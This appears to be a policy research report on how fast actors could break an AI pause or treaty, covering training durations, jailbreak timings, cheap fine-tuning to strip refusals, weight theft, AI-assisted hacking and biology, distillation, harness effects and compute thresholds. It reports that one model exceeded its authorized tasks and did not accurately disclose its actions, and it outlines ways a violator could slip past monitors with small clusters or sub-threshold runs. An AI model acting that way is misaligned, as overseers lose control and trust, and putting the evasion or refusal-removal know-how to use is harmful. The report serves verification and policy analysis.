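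That defense depends on competition, and a violator may have no competitors during a pause. If every other laboratory has stopped, nobody will overtake a developer whose run lasts two years. The growth rate would probably fall too, because fewer people would be publishing better algorithms and new chips might be controlled. If algorithms stopped improving but hardware kept improving at the current rate, 1/*g* would rise from 8.6 months to about 40. If the violator also couldn't get new chips, waiting to start would bring no benefit, and the argument would set no limit on the length of a run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* similarly says that, under ordinary competition, runs could last longer than a year if developers expect slower progress.

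A company tries to build the best model it can by a certain date, but someone breaking a pause may only need to reach a certain level of capability, and may prefer to use fewer chips because a smaller cluster is easier to hide. The 146-day run on 100,000 H100s could instead be done in a year on 40,000. Monitors would then have a smaller cluster to find but seven more months to find it, so the violator gains only if the smaller size lowers the chance of detection more than the extra time raises it.

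Nine months is a reasonable guide to how long competing companies train their models. But a secret run could last longer, so it would be a mistake for verifiers to stop looking for one after nine months.

### Why release dates mislead

The gaps between a company's releases can be much shorter than the time it takes to build each model, because companies work on several models at once. If each model takes a year and the company starts a new one every three months, it will also release one every three months. An observer who estimated build time from the public release dates could then conclude that a model takes three months to build instead of a year.

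OpenAI's work on successive versions of Astra overlapped in August 2026. On August 28, six days before it released Astra, it restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions. The time from Astra's release to the next version's release would therefore leave out at least some of the work on the next version.

Many releases reuse an existing pretrained model, so they don't count as new models here. A developer can do a little more post-training and release the result under a new name, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3.1 Think.

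Gaps between releases can also overstate build time, because a company may hold back a finished model to run safety tests, to wait for enough chips to serve customers, or to time its announcement. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that laboratories publish how long each generation took to build. This would give monitors a much better figure, provided that the laboratories reported when each stage began and ended.

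### What AI-assisted research may change

AI systems could shorten build time by taking over some of the research. They already help with training. OpenAI told reporters that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, according to a 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank.

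Most of the figures behind such forecasts come from the laboratories. Anthropic reports that its models now clearly outperform people on a task that involves speeding up a model's training, when both have the same limited time. In another experiment, its models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. Anthropic also found that over eight months its models had become much better at the loosely specified problems its technical staff work on.

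These results show that AI can do parts of the work quickly, but they don't show that new models arrive sooner. The safety experiment covered only one problem and two people. Outsiders have had little chance to check the companies' internal studies, and IFP argues that policymakers need better evidence. The evidence on overall progress is mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent Mythos models are above the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

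Even if AI tools greatly sped up research, they would shorten only some of the stages. Suppose that experiments take six months and training takes another five. If AI tools halve the time for experiments, build time falls from eleven months to eight. If experiments took no time, the five months of training would remain. Faster research can't make a chip run above its peak speed, and it does little to speed up power plant construction.

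Experiments also need chips. A system that thinks of new experiments ten times as fast as a person can't run them ten times as fast on the same cluster. But Denain and Wu point out that research uses chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. AI agents that work through the night could plausibly reduce all three.

AI could shorten the final run indirectly, by finding algorithms that need fewer FLOP for the same result. The same model would then take less time to train, and faster progress would make long runs less worthwhile for companies that are still competing. If algorithms improved tenfold each year instead of threefold, the best length for a run would fall from 8.6 months to about 4.6. A laboratory with its chips and method ready might then need less than the three months at the bottom of today's range, but a developer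 without a data center would still have to wait for one to be built or find one to rent.

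## How long it takes to turn an existing model to a forbidden use

Getting an existing model to help with something its developer forbids usually takes minutes or hours. It only requires changing which requests the model complies with, which takes few chips or none. The time depends on whether the person has an account on a company's service, the weights of an open-weight model, or the stolen weights of a closed one. Causing harm with the model's help can then take a few more hours or many weeks, depending on how much of the work the model can do itself.

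### Hosted models

A company that serves a closed model usually trains it to refuse certain requests and runs other programs that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. An ordinary customer has to get past both to put the model to a forbidden use, and security researchers call a method for doing this a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of forbidden request, so the attacker doesn't have to find a new method for each question.

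The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has published the most useful timings. In its early tests, safeguards were easy to bypass. In May 2024 its researchers tried basic attacks on four leading chatbots, and all four gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when they made five attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

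AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems that leading companies released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, because the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, though.

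*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that AISI's team more recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. The earlier seven-hour test concerned biology, one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards have weakened.

Many systems take much less time to break. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, so the modification time for those requests is zero. More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attacks, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The developer's effort on defenses mattered more,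 and outsiders can't easily judge that effort without testing the model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. This may overstate the improvement, since OpenAI builds some of its tests from attacks aimed at earlier models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, separately tested both models on requests it thought a model should refuse. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9%, up from 66.2% for Sol. It still answered about one request in six, though some of those answers may have carried little risk.

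OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI rated it partly on how much it harmed the model's performance. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that gave help with attacks on software, and the company then added countermeasures. One part of this searching used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours, or 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. These results suggest that breaking Astra's safeguards takes more effort than before, but they can't be converted into hours of expert time. OpenAI's searches had an advantage over a customer's because they could use the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies.

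A person who gets past the safeguards once may not keep the model's help for long. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored advice over many steps. Each request gives the company another chance to block the answer or ban the account. If the company fixes the weakness, the attacker has to find another. The six or seven hours in AISI's tests are the time to a first success, and getting help throughout a long project would probably take longer.

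Stealing an account could be a faster way to put a model to a forbidden use. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a more permissive version of its models, because defenders need to show that a flaw in their software is real before they fix it. On test tasks that asked for a working demonstration of such a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with vetted access. Someone who took over a vetted account would face much weaker safeguards, although OpenAI still monitors these accounts and blocks the most dangerous requests.

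### Downloaded weights

Most of these protections don't apply to an open-weight model. Whoever runs it can leave out the monitoring programs, so only the refusals trained into the weights remain, and AISI reports that basic techniques remove them cheaply. The developer can't repair the copies afterwards because it no longer controls them.

A rough calculation shows how little computing this might take. Suppose someone fine-tunes the K2 flagship on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or five million tokens in all. By the rule of six FLOP per token for every weight in use, that requires

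6 × 23.6 billion × 5 million ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

A server with eight chips as fast as the H100, running at 20% of peak speed, would do this in about seven and a half minutes. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the computing would cost about $3. The total cost would be higher, because the person has to prepare examples, load the model and probably try more than once. Adjusting every weight would also need more memory than one such server has. Even if these estimates are a hundred times too low, the work would take about half a day and cost about $300.

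Removing refusals only gives access to what the model can already do. A more determined attacker could also train the model to be better at the forbidden task. OpenAI tested this before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, by trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

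OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, stayed below the company's "High" level of danger in biology and cybersecurity even when testers used the company's own advanced training tools on it. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had also rated below "High" in both fields. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

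The study measured how far an attacker could get by fine-tuning, not how quickly. The result still matters for breakout time, because if fine-tuning can't bring a model to the forbidden level, its speed doesn't matter. OpenAI was judging its own model, and the findings contributed to its decision to release the model, so a repeat by outsiders would be more convincing.

The reassuring result also applies only to gpt-oss. AISI found in 2026 that two newer open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on a closed model can therefore delay wide misuse of a new capability, but perhaps only until an open-weight model catches up. Developers would have to repeat the worst-case test on each new open-weight model before releasing it.

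### Can developers make fine-tuning slower?

One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The model would then have no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out, so the attacker would have to teach it the subject from the beginning.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at Oxford, EleutherAI and AISI filtered out text on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models performed normally on unrelated tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They still did poorly after fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge, which ran for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, argued in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

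That is 60 times as many tokens as in the K2 example, but training a model this small on them takes little computing. At six FLOP per weight per token, training 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% of peak speed can do in about nine hours. The experiment shows that filtering can withstand about that much training, but not what would happen if someone used a hundred chips for a month. An attacker might also avoid training altogether by giving the model the missing documents to read.

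The results are less encouraging for biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly, and that a filtered model may contain some of the dangerous information even without fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the remaining sequences resemble those removed. AISI tested filtered protein models in 2026 and found the filtering effective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

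GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that in practice filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them completely. Even a delay could help, because some attackers will give up or make mistakes. A delay is less useful to a verifier, because fine-tuning on a private machine is hard to detect whether it takes ten minutes or ten days.

Filtering is also better suited to some subjects than others. Few users need a general-purpose model to explain how to make a biological virus more dangerous. But hacking draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming and network defense, so filtering it out would probably make the model worse at work that many customers pay for.

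### Stolen weights

A thief with a copy of a closed model is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight one, except that the model may be more capable. The monitoring programs run on the company's servers and aren't part of the copy, and the thief can fine-tune away the refusals. OpenAI also keeps a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it uses to measure abilities that the released model would refuse to show. A thief who took that version could probably use it as soon as it was running, without fine-tuning it first.

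The theft therefore takes up nearly all the time on this route. Breaking in could take an outsider months, while an employee with the right access might start copying the same day. The time needed to copy the files is easier to estimate. Copying the K2 flagship's weights takes minutes over a fast connection, but it would take a week if the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, and about 70 days at 1 megabit a second.

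OpenAI restricts outgoing traffic from its systems and monitors them for attempts to steal weights. It also encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, so a thief might need the keys as well as the files. These measures can lengthen the theft, which is the only stage at which the company could still stop the process. Once the thief has copied the weights to an outside server large enough to run the model, the remaining steps take no longer than they do for an open-weight model.

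### From help to harm

If a rule forbids the altered model itself, the breakout time is the few minutes or hours it takes to alter it. But most governments care about such a model because of what someone could do with it, and doing that may take much longer.

The best evidence for biology comes from a randomized trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were off, which largely removed the first step of getting past safeguards.

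The tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a modified virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

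Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance. The models may still have helped with parts of the work. People who had them succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they can't rule out that the models made no difference or even made success less likely.

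The effect was modest partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the second task. People in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

For breakout time, the fastest participants matter more than the average. Nine of 153 beginners finished within eight weeks, and a trained biologist would probably need less time. An attacker would also have to do work that the trial left out, such as finding a laboratory, buying materials without arousing suspicion, handling a dangerous organism and spreading it. The trial shows that a novice still faces weeks of difficult work even with a model's help, but it doesn't give a minimum time for a biological attack.

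Newer models may shorten that work. Astra scored 48% on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, where 36% was enough to beat four out of five experts. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus when they used a leading model instead of the internet alone. It also reports that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Hong and colleagues warn that written tests had overstated how useful the mid-2025 models were in practice, and the same may be true of these scores. Better advice also can't make cells grow faster, and participants had to keep a culture healthy through three successive rounds of growth to pass the cell task.

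Hacking is different because the model can do most of the work itself. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest attempt cost about $50 and the median one $168. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. Experts supervised those tests for safety but gave the model no advice.

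| Task | Who did the work | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a stand-in virus | Novices helped by mid-2025 models | Up to 8 weeks | 4 of 77 succeeded |
| Breaking into a simulated company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 hours 18 minutes at best, about 15 hours at the median | 12 of 12 attempts succeeded |
| Attacking a widely used browser | GPT-6 Astra | 29 hours, plus 12 to adapt the attack to the official release | Succeeded |
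| Gaining greater control of a protected operating system | GPT-6 Astra | Within 12 hours | Succeeded |

If getting past a hosted model's safeguards takes six hours and breaking into a network takes another 15, an attacker could do both in less than a day. This total combines tests of different models, so it is only a rough estimate. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's safeguards, which may take longer than six hours to defeat. Real targets can also be harder to break into. The security firm Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. An intruder also still has to do something harmful once inside, such as stealing data or shutting down a service.

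These times can also change abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into every time. Planners who based their estimate on the older model would have judged the attack out of reach, and a few months later they would have had none of the time they had counted on.

The time between a model's help and the harm that follows matters because it may offer a second chance to catch the violator. Someone making a virus has to obtain equipment, biological materials and often the help of other people, so a supplier or colleague might notice something weeks after the model's safeguards failed. A hacker leaves fewer such traces, and the first outsider to notice may be the owner of the network under attack, with only hours to react.

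Other forbidden uses cause harm gradually. A government that promised not to use AI to identify dissidents could start doing so the same day with a model it already has, and no one could detect that in time to prevent the first arrests. But it would probably have to run the system for months to find most of the dissidents, so even late detection could protect some of them.

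## How long it takes to make an existing model more capable, and when that counts as building a new one

A developer can make an existing model more capable without another pretraining run by training it further with reinforcement learning, training it on a stronger model's answers, letting it use more computation on each answer, or putting it in a better harness.

| Method | What changes | Rough time before the gain |
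|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights | Weeks to months |
| Distillation | The weights of the model that learns | About a week of training for a small model, plus perhaps a month to collect the answers |
| More computation per answer | A setting | None |
| Better harness | The software around the model | Minutes to change a setting, probably days or weeks to write new software |

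In their 2023 survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that most such methods improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. That figure is out of date for some models, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

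### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works only on tasks at which the model already succeeds occasionally, because otherwise the training has no successes to reinforce. A program must also be able to score the model's attempts quickly. That is easy when the task is to make software pass its tests, but hard when the result is a cell culture that takes a week to grow.

The Allen Institute's extra 21 days of training for Olmo 3.1 Think were a modest effort. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has gone much further. According to its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor built the coding model Composer 1.5 by applying 20 times as much reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. It released Composer 1.5 in February 2026, a few months after Composer 1.

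Composer 2 followed in March and Composer 2.5 in May. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that both start from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third in a ranking of coding agents by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. So Cursor got close to the top in one valuable skill, coding, by starting from a model anyone can download. The two months between the two releases don't measure the training time, since work on the models may have overlapped.

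Reinforcement learning may also explain much of OpenAI's recent progress. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on one pretrained model, GPT-4o. This is an analyst's claim, not a disclosure by OpenAI. If it is right, post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement, and a ban on new pretraining runs would not have prevented most of it.

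The pretrained model still matters. Cursor's Sasha Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that when the company trained the model to predict text better before reinforcement learning, the model also did better afterwards. Cursor and SpaceXAI are now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. Cursor expects a major leap in capability, which suggests that it doesn't think more reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5 would be enough to achieve this.

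At this scale, reinforcement learning is no longer quick. Denain and Wu assume that it achieves only 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. On 2,048 H100s, a reinforcement learning run that used as many FLOP as the K2 flagship's pretraining (about 2.1 × 10²⁴) would therefore take two to eight months, whereas the pretraining itself would take five to twelve weeks. Monitors who watch large clusters would have at least as much time to notice the reinforcement learning as the pretraining.

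### Distillation

A developer can distill a strong model (the teacher) into another model (the student) without the teacher's weights. An account with the company that serves the teacher can be enough, as long as the company doesn't notice the distillation and close the account.

The training itself can be small. If each of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accused MiniMax of taking from Claude contained 2,000 tokens, they would come to 26 billion tokens in all. Training a student with 30 billion weights on them would take

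6 × 30 billion × 26 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak speed could do this in less than nine days.

Collecting the answers would probably take longer. At 50 tokens a second, one conversation would take more than 16 years to produce 26 billion tokens, so the developer would have to run many at once. With 200 running day and night, it would take about a month. Outsiders are also most likely to notice at this stage, because the requests pass through the teacher's servers.

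Distillation mainly transfers the abilities that appear in the teacher's answers. A student trained on answers about programming won't learn much chemistry from them, and a small student may lack the capacity for all of a large teacher's knowledge. Distillation also gives the student little that the teacher can't already do, so a developer can use it to catch up with a leader but would need other methods to get ahead.

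### More computation per answer

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or if it makes several attempts and picks the best. Neither requires new training once the model can reason this way. The user changes a setting and pays for the extra tokens.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, show how much reasoning effort can affect a model's performance. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a simple harness, the model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum.

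More reasoning didn't always raise Astra's score or the cost of the test. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, better than at the low setting. The whole test cost about $26,000 at the maximum setting and $38,000 at the low one, perhaps because a player that plans well wastes fewer moves.

Using more computation per answer may be a cheap substitute for training. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this ratio rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. If Ord is even roughly right, a violator who couldn't hide a large training run might get some of the same benefit by using more computation for each answer.

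A violator who relied on longer reasoning instead of more training would have to spend the extra computation on every answer, whereas training improves every later use. This matters little to someone who wants to find one flaw in one computer network, but much more to a government that wants to read millions of messages. Longer reasoning also can't supply facts the model never learned, unless the model can look them up.

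### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize published two results for Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, but the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations so that the model can continue using its earlier work.

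| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Reasoning effort for that score | Maximum | High |
| Cost of that test | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning turned off | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter than in the Standard harness, and on games it solved in both at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

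Both columns are for the same weights, so the difference comes from the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra loses its reasoning after each request and has to rebuild it from its notes. The adapter probably removes this handicap rather than teaching Astra a new ability.

ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models from different companies, because every model is tested with the same minimal harness and without its maker's own features. It also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra does with the tools its maker built for it, which is closer to what a customer would get.

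People quickly confused the two. A widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the new model accounts for a large gain even without the adapter.

It isn't clear how far a good harness can make up for a weaker model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and shortening long conversations tripled Sol's scores. Tripling the 7.8% would give about 23%, still far below Astra's score. But Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the open-source Strands harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the published 30.16% to 99.95%. The harness's developers ran that test themselves, so the result needs independent confirmation.

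Results on ARC-AGI-3 may also overstate how much harnesses help on other tasks. Its games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, which makes good notes and small search programs unusually useful. A harness may help less with a research project in which nobody knows what success would look like.

Capable models can now write part of a harness themselves. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. This could shorten the time people need to adapt a model to a new task.

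This is a problem for verification because the same weights can both comply with a rule and violate it. If an agreement banned models that score above 80% on such a test, Astra would comply in the Standard harness and violate the ban in the adapter. Its operator could exceed the limit in minutes by turning on two features, so the breakout time would be close to zero, and inspectors of chips or training runs would see nothing unusual.

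### When more training makes a new model

A verifier could once tell building a model from modifying one by the amount of training. For EngGPT2, post-training took less than 1% of total FLOP. But Cursor reports that post-training for Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining its base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85% of the model's compute. The remaining 15% would be the original Kimi K2.5.

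These are among the newest published figures, but they may not be typical. Part of the 85% is continued pretraining on code, and Cursor has an interest in stressing how much of the model is its own work. Leading laboratories also pretrain much larger models, which would make the same amount of reinforcement learning a smaller share of the total.

OpenAI may soon provide a more important example. In September 2026 it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI still plans to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that cites the Wall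 Street Journal.

Those models would need no new pretraining run. If OpenAI improves them mainly by reinforcement learning, only post-training and testing remain, which would take perhaps weeks or a few months. A treaty that banned new pretraining would not stop a laboratory in this position. Negotiators would need to know which unreleased base models each laboratory already holds, just as negotiators of the Iran deal needed to know the size of Iran's uranium stockpile.

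A rule could instead limit the total computing behind a model, however the developer divides it. The rule would have to define what counts. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into producing attempts. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight in use, and training on it takes about 6. If a developer trains on only one in four attempts of equal length, producing the attempts takes about 8 FLOP for every 6 used in training, so reporting only the training would leave out more than half of the computing.

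Distillation leaves a larger gap, because the student's total doesn't include the computing used to train the teacher. Totals also usually exclude experiments and abandoned models.

Even an honest developer can get different compute totals from different methods. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) offer a hardware-based approach, which starts from the chips and how long they ran, and an architecture-based approach, which starts from the model's design and the amount of data. The hardware-based approach requires an estimate of utilization. Denain and Wu's range for reinforcement learning is 5% to 20%, so the same chips running for the same time could have done four times as much arithmetic at the top of the range as at the bottom.

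### Where three rules draw the line

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as documenting how they trained the models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

The one-third figure is a presumption. The Commission wants regulators to judge case by case whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed figure instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this as one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, the EU's category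 for the most capable models, and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

The new provider's duties usually cover only its own changes. But if the model carries systemic risk, it must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. By contrast, the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that any later training by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model.

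California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI, covers models trained with more than a fixed total of 10²⁶ operations. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer toward that total. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used or intends to use that much computing, so one that briefly fine-tunes another company's frontier model apparently doesn't qualify.

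SB 53 has a looser test for when a changed model needs a new public report. Large developers set their own criteria for when a change is substantial enough to require one, and must describe those criteria in their safety frameworks, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

The strictest of the three rules is only a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Below those limits, only runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from inspectors.

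The draft treaty sets a lower limit for post-training because of existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Many have public weights, so the treaty couldn't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues argue that it could stop people from making large changes to them. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training.

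Here is how the three rules handle four difficult cases.

| Case | EU guidelines | SB 53 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning as large as pretraining | New model if another company does it, same model if the original developer does | Counts in full toward 10²⁶ | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |
| Small model distilled from a large one | Usually far below one-third | Usually far below 10²⁶ | Needs approval only above 10²² FLOP |
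| Many small changes in sequence | Depends on whether regulators treat them as one | One developer's changes add up | Limits apply to each run |
| Unchanged weights in a new harness | No training compute to compare | Adds nothing to the total | Outside the training limits |

**Reinforcement learning as large as pretraining.** Composer 2.5 would easily count as a new model under the EU test, because Cursor's added training was nearly six times as large as Moonshot's original training. If Moonshot had done the same added training, the result would still count as the old model. Treating the two cases differently makes sense for assigning legal duties, since Moonshot would already have them, but it doesn't help a verifier find out whether someone has made a model more capable.

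SB 53 counts pretraining and post-training compute toward the same threshold, but that threshold is high, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Doubling the K2 flagship's compute through reinforcement learning would bring its total to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4% of the threshold. The same doubling would put a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining over the threshold. The MIRI draft would prohibit both doublings, and the reinforcement learning in the K2 case would use about 21 times the compute that the draft allows for post-training.

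**A small model distilled from a large one.** All three rules handle distillation badly, because the student gains capability from computing that someone else did. Suppose the developer of the earlier student with 30 billion weights had pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens, using about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The distillation run of 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP is less than 0.2% of that. Adding the compute the teacher used to generate the answers would still leave the total far below one-third.

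The distillation also falls below the level at which MIRI's inspectors would have to approve it. EU regulators could still decide that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, since they can look beyond the compute figure, but they would first have to learn that the distillation had happened. A limit on the student model's measured abilities would be more useful than a limit on its training.

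A company could make four changes to a model in sequence, each using 30% of the original training compute. Together they would use more compute than the original training, though none would reach one-third of it alone. SB 53 handles this best because it counts compute cumulatively, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms. It works less well if several companies each improve the model a little and pass it on, because each may use too little compute to fall under the law.

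Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see every run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse one that continued a suspicious series. They would not see smaller runs, so the draft also limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, and they consider the two-year effort somewhat impractical. But the cluster could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks through a series of short runs, each below the level that requires approval.

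That calculation assumes the chips run at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision number format. At Denain and Wu's rates for reinforcement learning, 16 H100s would need at least a year. The small cluster therefore hinders fine-tuning and distillation less than it hinders reinforcement learning.

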